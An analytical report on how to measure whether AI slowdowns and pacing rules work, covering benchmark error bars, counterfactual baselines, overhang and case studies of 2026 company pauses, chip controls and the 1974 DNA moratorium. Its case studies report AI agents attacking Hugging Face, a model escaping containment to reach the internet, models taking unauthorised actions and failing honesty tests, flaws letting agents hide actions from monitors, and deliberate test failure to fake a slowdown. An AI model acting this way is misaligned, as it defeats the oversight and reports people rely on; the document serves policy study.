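METR's published error bars give a rough idea of how long a policy would have to run before anyone could see its effect. This example assumes a 16-hour starting horizon and a slowdown that lengthens the doubling time from four months to eight. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from about half the estimate to 3.4 times it. The last column applies the same proportions to the slower trend.

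| Months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Error range around the slower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 hours | 27 hours | 14 to 93 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 45 hours | 24 to 156 hours |
| 18 | 362 hours | 76 hours | 40 to 262 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 128 hours | 68 to 440 hours |

After six months, a reading of 27 hours would still be compatible with full speed. The two trends differ by a factor of 2^(t/8) after t months, which passes 3.4 after about 14 months. The wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12, raises that to about 20 months. If the full-speed figure is also a measurement with its own error bar, the two ranges take between 21 and 29 months to separate completely.

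By this standard, even a complete six-month halt would be hard to detect from a single measurement. The horizon would stay at 16 hours instead of reaching 45, and that 2.8-fold difference is within the error bar. People would notice that nobody had trained a new model, but a government trying to prove a slowdown from test results after six months would probably fail.

The ECI is better for detecting a slowdown. If the index rose at half its previous pace, it would fall 7 points further behind the old trend each year. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score extends about 3 points either way. With an interval that wide around the slower score, the old trend would fall outside it after about six months. If the score expected from the old trend had an equally wide interval, the two intervals would stop overlapping after about 11 months.

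These times are pessimistic in one respect, because they come from comparing single readings. When two models attempt the same tasks, their estimates share some of the same errors, so the comparison is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Fitting a trend to many models also improves precision. METR's first estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211 days. A doubling time of 330 days, twice as long, would have been clearly distinguishable from that, but the estimate used nearly three years of models.

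The error bars also don't account for changes to the test. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and this cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, making AI progress appear about a quarter faster. A similar change during a pacing agreement could hide a real slowdown or create the appearance of one.

METR's work at Anthropic is a practical check on these calculations, since a doubling of the pace should be about as easy to detect as a halving. With a year of data and access to internal results, the team could conclude that progress had probably sped up, but one defensible analysis gave a factor of only 1.1, which is almost no change.

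### Gaming the measures

Public indexes can include only the models that companies let outsiders test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a jump at Mythos and otherwise little change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when its internal models are included. If a company under a pacing agreement kept training at full speed but delayed every release by six months, its public ECI score would stay flat for those six months and then rise at the old rate, about 7 points below its previous trend.

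A company could also fake a slowdown by releasing a model that deliberately failed some of its tests. Companies normally want high scores, so evaluators have had more reason to look for cheating that raises them. METR, for example, uses software and human reviewers to look for runs where a model took a shortcut instead of doing the task. A limit on capability would give companies a reason to want low scores. Measures from inside the company could then help expose the deception, because evaluators would have good reason to retest a model that scored badly on research tasks but led a growing share of the company's own research.

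If a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, the model's score rises more than its ability. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell when it included models from developers other than Anthropic. METR suggested one possible reason is that those developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

This could also make a pacing agreement look more successful than it was. If companies trained heavily on the tests before the agreement and stopped afterwards, scores would rise more slowly even if real capability grew as fast as before. Evaluators could check by giving the old and new models questions that no company had seen.

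## Estimating what would have happened without the slowdown

The effect of a slowdown is the difference between actual progress and the progress that would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter. Suppose a pacing rule takes effect and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 10 points over the next year. If the index would otherwise have risen by 14 points, its recent annual rate, the rule prevented more than a quarter of the year's progress. If AI research was speeding up and the index would have risen by 20, the rule prevented half. If companies were short of chips and the index would have risen by only 10 anyway, the rule had no effect.

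### Delay, lower rate and catch-up

A "slowdown" can involve three different effects. A one-time delay makes everything arrive later by a fixed amount. A lower growth rate widens the gap between actual progress and progress without the slowdown for as long as it lasts. Catch-up growth after a restriction ends closes some or all of that gap.

The table shows three hypothetical policies, with progress measured by how many months it would have taken at the old pace. Two of the policies halt progress for the second half of the first year, and the third halves the rate throughout.

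| Months since the start | No policy | Halt, then the old rate | Half the old rate | Halt, then catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 24 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| 36 | 36 | 30 | 18 | 36 |
| 48 | 48 | 42 | 24 | 48 |

Under all three policies, AI is six months behind schedule after a year. Three years later, it is still six months behind under one policy, two years behind under another, and back on schedule under the third. After the first year, a government could correctly announce a six-month slowdown under any of these policies, but it couldn't yet know whether the delay would last, grow or disappear.

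A halt would still have some value if progress later caught up, because people would have longer to prepare for the first delayed models. But in the second year they would have to cope with 18 months' worth of progress in 12 months.

### How a restriction leaks

When one route to AI progress is restricted, progress can continue by another. A company that can't use more computation, for example, can look for better algorithms, many of which take little computation to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation their inventors had used. About half would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight of Nvidia's H100 chips would also have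 allowed about half. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation to test, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments and any later work to confirm that an idea works in large models. Among new ideas that took significant computation to develop, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap that would have done little in the past might do more by 2028.

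*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect caps to work better than this. Some algorithms save much more computation in large models than in small ones. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers limited to small experiments might therefore find a good idea and not realise how good it was. The paper concludes that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, but it extrapolates to frontier models from experiments about 100,000 times smaller.

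Better data is another substitute for computation. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people usually call algorithmic progress, and companies could still improve their data under a cap on training runs.

Work can also move to companies or countries that the rule doesn't bind. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the illegal laboratories Nora Belrose feared could connect remotely to hardware abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety could join foreign companies without leaving home. Companies that stayed could exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently.

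How much this matters depends on how quickly outsiders can reproduce what the leaders have already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If it falls 16-fold a year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP two years later. If it falls threefold a year, the lowest estimate that *The Closing Window* cites, the developer would need about 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would find the smaller run much harder to detect.

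Developers may also rush to finish work before a rule starts. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause could generate training data in advance and use it afterwards. States expecting a ban could stockpile chips, according to *The Closing Window*. Rushing can make a rule look more effective than it was. If companies complete three months of the next year's progress before the rule starts, the first year under the rule will show only nine months of progress, even if the rule has no other effect. An evaluator should therefore measure from the date when companies first expected the rule.

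### Overhang

Unused chips and methods can also build up while a restriction is in force, undoing some of the slowdown once it ends. Opponents of a pause argue that it would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump, leaving no time to find faults in the models that would have come in between.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out four considerations. The first is whether a company that stops and restarts can catch up to where it would have been, or can only continue from where it stopped. The answer is probably somewhere in between. A company with enough chips could attempt a training run 100 times larger than its last one, but it would not have learned from a run 10 times larger first.

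The second consideration is how the restriction ends. A jump happens only if companies evade the limit or governments lift it suddenly, perhaps because it expires, a court strikes it down or a rival's breakthrough causes panic. Raising the limit gradually avoids most of the problem.

Third, AI progress makes further progress easier. Better models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff, data and research tools. A company that paused would miss some of these and find it harder to catch up.

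The last question is how harmful a delayed jump would be compared with steady progress. AI Impacts thinks rushing through the capability levels just below very dangerous AI would be worse, because safety researchers can learn the most at those levels.

The first consideration also determines whether a leading company would lose its lead by pausing alone. If the company could jump to where it would have been without the pause, it would lose little of its lead. If it could only resume from where it stopped, it would lose its lead, but there would be no jump. Astral Codex Ten lists both the jump and the lost lead as drawbacks of a simple pause, but the more serious one is, the less serious the other must be.

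There is little historical evidence for large overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for cases where an outside event paused progress and rapid growth then returned it to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress largely stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. After drivers began using jet engines in cars in 1963, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite reach the old trend.

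The researcher suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and researchers leave a field they expect to remain restricted. And when a ban removes a major source of demand for some input, suppliers have less reason to keep improving it. AI is a major source of demand for advanced chips, so a complete halt would probably slow chip development too.

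This last reason is much weaker for the rules that people now propose. If companies must use 70% of their chips to serve customers, they will keep buying chips, and they could switch all of them to research the day the rule ends. An overhang is therefore more likely after a limit on research than after a ban on all AI. By contrast, policies that make chips more expensive or scarcer don't leave companies with a stock of unused chips.

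Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement, would create an especially large overhang because it would hold back software from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make a runaway loop of AI improving AI about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the loop would therefore run about 25 times as fast as in 2030, and progress that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

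*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the extra compute, partly because developers could use it for methods that are safer but less efficient. It also cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips at first and letting software improve slowly. The drawback of this approach is that new algorithms can leak to secret projects much more easily than new chips can.

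### A two-year freeze in numbers

In the earlier invented example, freezing training compute cut the growth of effective compute from twelvefold a year to threefold. Because growth multiplies, the fair way to compare the two rates is by their logarithms:

ln 3 ÷ ln 12 = 0.44

Progress would continue at about 44% of its old pace.

Current estimates imply a smaller effect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for software efficiency is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At those rates, a freeze would leave 59% of the old pace, or 30% to 71% across the interval. These percentages assume that software would keep improving as fast as before.

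Suppose the freeze lasts two years, and companies can then use all their stored chips immediately. At the invented rates of fourfold a year for compute and threefold a year for efficiency, effective compute would have grown 144-fold without the freeze. The table shows how far below that level effective compute would be after the chips came back, and how long it would take to make up the gap at the old pace.

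| During the freeze | Effective compute after the chips return | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips accumulate fourfold a year, efficiency grows threefold | 144 | None |
| Chips fourfold, efficiency only twofold | 64 | 4 months |
| Chips only twofold, efficiency threefold | 36 | 7 months |
| Both only twofold | 16 | 11 months |
| No extra chips, efficiency threefold | 9 | 13 months |

In these examples, a two-year freeze therefore delays AI by at most about a year, and possibly not at all. The delay depends on what happens to chip production and algorithms, which the rule may not cover.

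The net delay also depends on which level of capability matters. Without the freeze, effective compute would have reached 12 times its starting level after one year and 144 times after two. With the freeze and a full return of the chips, it would pass both levels on the last day of the second year, so models at the lower level would arrive a year late and those at the higher level on time. Safety researchers would lose a year in which they could have studied the models in between.

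A gradual return would avoid this. If the regulator let training compute grow eightfold a year after the freeze, compute would return to its old trend in four years. During those years, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year, which is only 28% faster than the old pace on a logarithmic scale.

How much a delay improves safety depends on how people use it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95% figure depends on the writer's confidence in a plan they helped design.

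### What the models of AI progress predict

The arithmetic above treats algorithms and compute as separate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. As long as compute for training and for experiments grow together, their model implies that

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

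Here γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much it helps to run more experiments, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If these stay constant, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of the time horizon. Under a complete freeze, the time horizon's growth would fall gradually towards zero instead of settling at 44% of its old pace.

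Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theoretical model by comparing AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory implies, although the authors don't consider two families decisive. The theory assumes there is no runaway loop in which AI systems doing research make rapid progress without more chips. If such a loop is possible, a compute freeze would be much less effective than the formula implies.

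The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for that loop and forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. The group used the model to simulate the minimum compute shares described earlier, which leave 5% of compute for capabilities research, starting when coding is automated. It assumed that safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as another 5% of compute would. The shares add the most time at low levels of capability, while the nine-month rule for research models adds the most at high levels. Starting the shares before coding is automated delays that milestone but adds less time after it.

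In an online discussion, a forecaster used a version of the same model to estimate the effect of halting growth in compute for training and experiments. In the model's default scenario, AI automates coding in 2030 and reaches superintelligence 16 months later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, AI automates coding in March 2031 and reaches superintelligence four years after that. If it stops growing at the start of 2027, AI doesn't automate coding until 2039. Stopping earlier has a much larger effect because the missed experiments add up.

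The forecaster roughly estimates that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from more compute for experiments and the rest from more people. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* gives another reason for the slowdown. With less compute, developers need better software to reach the same capability, so they have used up more of the easy improvements by the time they reach it.

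| Restriction | Modelled effect | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute frozen, simple arithmetic | 44% of the old pace | Algorithms improve as fast as before |
| Compute growth halved, Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon grows half as fast | Experiments limit progress, and AI researchers can't replace them |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety, AI Futures Project | Most time gained at lower capability | Safety research adds little to capabilities |
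| Only older models for research, AI Futures Project | Most time gained at higher capability | Newer models speed up research a great deal |
| Compute growth ends in 2029, forecaster's run | Last stage about three times as long | More automated coding can't make up for missing experiments |

These assumptions can matter more than the policy. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The models are more useful for comparing two policies under the same assumptions than for predicting when either outcome would happen.

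### Building a baseline

The simplest baseline extends the old trend past the start of the rule, which works only if the trend would otherwise have continued. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that compute growth will slow anyway, because larger projects take longer to plan and build. When Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's spending projections into their model, AI reached a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A government that introduced an ineffective rule in 2028 could therefore claim credit for a four-year delay. But if automated research is speeding up AI progress, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, the old trend is too low a baseline, and an effective rule could look like a failure.

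Uncertainty about efficiency makes the baseline even less certain. Epoch AI's interval implies that effective compute would grow between 10-fold and 250-fold a year without a rule, so 20-fold growth with a rule could be 30% faster than the baseline or 46% slower on a log scale. Measuring efficiency the same way before and after the rule would cancel some of this error, but it wouldn't show whether the rate was about to change.

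Forecasts can allow for changes that a trend line misses. Before a rule starts, forecasters could record the value they expect a named index to have on a set date, with and without the rule, so that they couldn't later adjust the baseline to suit the result. If the rule passes, nobody can check the forecast for a world without it, so its credibility depends on how well the same people predicted earlier years. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, which soon looked too low, shows how far an expert can miss within a year.

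Governments are more likely to restrict AI when it is advancing alarmingly fast, so a forecaster asked a year before the decision might expect a higher score if a rule passes than if it doesn't, even if they believe the rule would slow AI down. Asking just before the decision, when forecasters know nearly as much as the government, reduces this problem.

Economists often estimate a policy's effect by using a comparison group. They measure how much a group under the policy changed and subtract the change in a similar group without it. This works when the policy doesn't affect the second group. But AI companies copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and compete for the same chips, so slowing some of them could also affect the others.

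Suppose a restricted company and an unrestricted one would each have gained 14 points on the capabilities index, and a rule cuts the restricted company's gain to 7. The true effect is 7 points. If the unrestricted company relied on copying its rival and now gains only 11, the comparison gives an effect of 4. If the unrestricted company instead hires its rival's researchers and gains 17, the comparison gives 10. The comparison can therefore understate or overstate the effect, and the scores alone don't show which.

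A synthetic control is a weighted mix of comparison groups that matches the restricted group's past. For example, economists estimated the effect of California's 1988 tobacco-control programme by comparing the state with a mix of other states. AI has too few frontier companies for this to work well. A rule that covered all of them would leave only weaker companies for comparison, and those may improve faster because they have more to copy.

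A small comparison group also makes chance hard to rule out. The usual check is to treat each comparison company in turn as if it had been the restricted one and see how often a gap as large appears. With five comparison companies, the restricted company would have the largest gap of the six by chance one time in six. Adding more companies would help only if they resembled the leaders and didn't learn from them.

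The most practical baseline is probably a model that forecasters publish before the rule starts, along with its assumptions and a range for each input. Auditors could later supply the real figures for chip deliveries, research compute and staff. If a factory fire cut the supply of chips by a fifth, the forecasters could rerun the model with that shortage to avoid crediting the rule with the fire's effect. They would have to treat a drop in chip orders differently, because the rule might have caused it.

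## Slowdowns that have been tried

Companies and governments have halted or restricted AI work several times since 2022, and in the 1970s biologists stopped some of their own experiments. The pause that the 2023 open letter requested never happened. A case might show that a halt is feasible, that it changed how people work, or that it slowed the frontier, and it can show some of these without the others. For example, if a company stopped training for two weeks, restarted with much better security and still finished its next model on the original date, the halt would have been feasible and useful but would not have slowed the frontier.

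### OpenAI's summer pause

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI held back some of its research. It announced this on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes four overlapping stoppages:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time.
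- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date.
- It paused many jobs involving Astra, its next model, until it could move them to more secure systems.

News reports give different dates for the start of the pause. Condon puts it in July, while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first mentioned pausing some work in August. They may be describing different stoppages, since the halt to running models came right after the attack and the restrictions on Astra came later.

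OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning began between 19 July and 4 August, though the company gives no start date. OpenAI presents the pause as a response to the attack, and the timeline in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that it detected its agents' activity on 19 July. On 18 August the company described the pause in the past tense, so it must have started by 4 August. The pause therefore started before OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, although the company cites early evidence about Astra as another reason for going slower.

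Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems, look for weaknesses by attacking them, and extend its monitoring, but it didn't publish a test that it had to pass before restarting. Its condition for resuming the largest run was "more evidence of alignment", but it didn't say how much. That run was still on hold on 26 August.

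OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged dangerous plans, but was not running it on the evaluations that led to the attack. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the work it covers. It also calculated that the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

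OpenAI made these claims about itself, and outsiders have checked only some of its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

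The effect on the pace of progress is much less clear. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "delays to frontier research", but didn't say how long they were. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), at most five weeks after it first judged that the model might be critically dangerous.

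Even if the pause had set OpenAI back two full weeks, the delay would have been too small to detect in test scores. Two weeks of progress adds about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, far less than the error range around a recent model's score. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI's research did slow down that autumn, this shortage could have been part of the reason.

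On a smaller scale, Anthropic similarly paused parts of its work after its own models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, then resumed most of them under new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that neither company was stopping. In August, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

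### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

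OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. Condon dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long instead of eleven. The company's dates are the better guide to when work stopped, but outsiders learned of the pause only when it was almost half over.

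The condition for restarting was more definite than in the summer. OpenAI would resume training after it validated its fixes and did more adversarial testing, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and Reuters reports that OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training. The testing could have gone badly, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided when the results were good enough. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had reached the internet. It planned to start a new run with better alignment methods.

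The pause changed how OpenAI trains its models. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Once someone gives the order, a research job's output should stop within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That addresses the fault that let the September run continue for hours. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it treats full safety cases (evidence-based arguments about risk, like those in aviation) only as a goal to work towards.

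Release dates don't show whether the pause in training slowed OpenAI down. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at its tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against its tendency to take unauthorised actions. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a cancelled October release and adds that the model had failed honesty tests. In both accounts, OpenAI attributed the decision to the test results, not the pause.

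GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, between two and seven weeks after the October date planned for its predecessor. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the pause, because the failed tests might have caused the whole delay, and customers eventually got a newer model than the one they had been expecting. The pause also didn't stop all releases. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another model four days after announcing the pause. During a training pause, a company can still release models it has already finished training.

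OpenAI has said it expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. If it does, it could make the next pause more informative by publishing each affected run's planned length and end date before stopping, and the actual ones afterwards.

### The June withdrawal

The US government's ban on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 19 days. The Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models on 12 June 2026, and the government allowed them back on 1 July.

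A government can therefore take a frontier model away from its users quickly, at least when the model runs on the company's own computers. The same order would have done little about a model whose weights anyone could download.

The withdrawal slowed deployment but did not halt development, because Anthropic could still train new models while customers waited for the old ones. It might even have had more chips for research, since it no longer had to run the withdrawn models. METR later worked inside the company and found that its models had improved faster since October 2025 than before, which makes a serious interruption in June unlikely. A small one is still possible, because staff dealing with a government order for three weeks would have had less time for research.

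Someone who measured AI progress only by the best publicly available model would have concluded that AI got worse on 12 June and then advanced very rapidly on 1 July, although the models had not changed.

### Chip controls as a natural experiment

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. These controls have lasted far longer than any company's pause, and they have no end condition. They are also closer to an experiment, because they restrict companies in one country while similar companies elsewhere can still buy the chips.

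But the US government has kept changing the strength of the controls. Nvidia responded to the original rules with the H800, a version of its best chip that exchanged data with other chips more slowly but did AI calculations just as fast. The government banned sales of that chip to China in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China a weaker one, the H20, until April 2025, when the government began to require a licence. Three months later, the government agreed to grant licences. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

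*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries.

The controls have probably still left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI computing clusters found about 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, failed, and had to go back to Nvidia's. This is direct evidence of a delay, but it concerns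 one model and comes from unnamed sources.

It is harder to show that the controls widened the gap in capability. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project later estimated the US lead at four to eight months. Neither estimate suggests that the lead has grown steadily.

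The *AI Index Report 2025* from Stanford University found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. It used ratings from a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model's rating was 9.3% higher than the top Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. The rating scale has no natural zero, so these percentages are less informative than they look. Voters may also prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and most of their questions are too easy to separate the strongest models.

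The gap might have narrowed without the controls, so a steady gap doesn't prove that they failed. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it can't show whether the trend changed. The United States also isn't a clean comparison group, because Chinese companies learn from American models.

A rough calculation shows how much that learning might matter. If China has a fifth of America's computing power, and the computation used for training grows fivefold a year, Chinese companies using the same methods should be about a year behind, considerably longer than an average lag of seven months. Copying American methods and training on the outputs of American models could explain the difference. But the one-year figure assumes that Chinese and American companies devote the same share of their chips to training, and the lag could also be shorter because Chinese companies devote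 a larger share.

Whether the gap has widened also depends on whether it is measured in months or in points on the Epoch index. If China stays seven months behind while progress at the frontier doubles from 7 to 14 points a year, the difference between the two countries' best models grows from about four points to eight. Supporters of the controls could reasonably call that a wider gap, and critics could reasonably say that China had kept up.

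DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, became the main example for both sides. DeepSeek reported training it in less than two months on 2,048 H800s, using 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 was a very good American chip that Nvidia had sold legally through a loophole in the controls, so V3 is weak evidence about what China could do under controls without that loophole. Critics of the controls nonetheless took V3 as proof that a Chinese company didn't need the best American chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that chips would matter more as companies came to need millions of them.

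Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese rivals to develop their own chips. Huang has an interest in selling to China, just as Amodei has an interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors. Huang's argument is still plausible over a longer period. Controls could slow Chinese AI for several years and then become useless once Chinese factories can supply enough good chips.

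The controls have probably slowed some Chinese developers by an unknown amount, but the American lead, measured in months, hasn't clearly widened. Their effects aren't evidence that the frontier slowed. American companies have set the frontier throughout this period, and the controls were never meant to restrain them. If the controls left more chips for American buyers, they might have helped the frontier advance slightly faster.

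### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists had a clearer idea of what would end their pause. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe and let it escape. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two kinds of experiment.

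One kind of experiment gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into molecules that could copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter asked only for extra care with experiments that put DNA from animals into bacteria, which let much of the field continue.

The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting on the problem, which gave everyone a date to work towards. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that, after a seven-month moratorium, most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions suited to each experiment, but that a few experiments were still too dangerous.

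Berg later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories had observed the pause. It also changed practice for years afterwards. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules that divided experiments into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratories to sealed ones. The rules also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The institutes relaxed the rules from 1979, as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than people had feared.

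Nobody knows how much the moratorium slowed biology, but it did not cripple the field. Scientists used recombinant bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, four years after the letter, and the product reached American patients in 1982. These dates don't show when insulin would have arrived without the moratorium.

The comparison with AI holds in some ways. The people who knew the technology best raised the alarm, as happened with AI in 2026. They stopped particular experiments instead of all research, and when they resumed, they matched the precautions to the danger. OpenAI's offline training environments follow a similar idea, since they let risky work continue in a place it should be unable to escape.

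The comparison with AI also fails in ways that matter more for a long slowdown. Recombinant DNA was a small field in 1974, and much of its money came from governments, which could refuse grants to anyone who ignored the rules. A laboratory that waited seven months might lose the credit for a discovery, but no company would lose billions of dollars in sales. Biologists could also test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, whereas an advanced AI model might recognise a test and behave differently.

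The moratorium also had no way to detect secret work. In the same years the Soviet Union was building a hidden biological weapons programme that aimed to use the new genetics, and Western governments learned its scale only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The programme does not prove that anyone broke the moratorium during those seven months. But a pause among scientists who publish their results is weak evidence about whether a government with a military motive would join one.

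### Halting, changing and slowing

The cases support the three findings to very different degrees.

| Case | A halt is feasible | It changed practice | It slowed the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Yes, for part of one company's research | Yes, mostly by the company's own account | Some delay to research, of unknown length |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes, for one company's most capable models | Yes, with offline training and faster shutdown | No measurable evidence |
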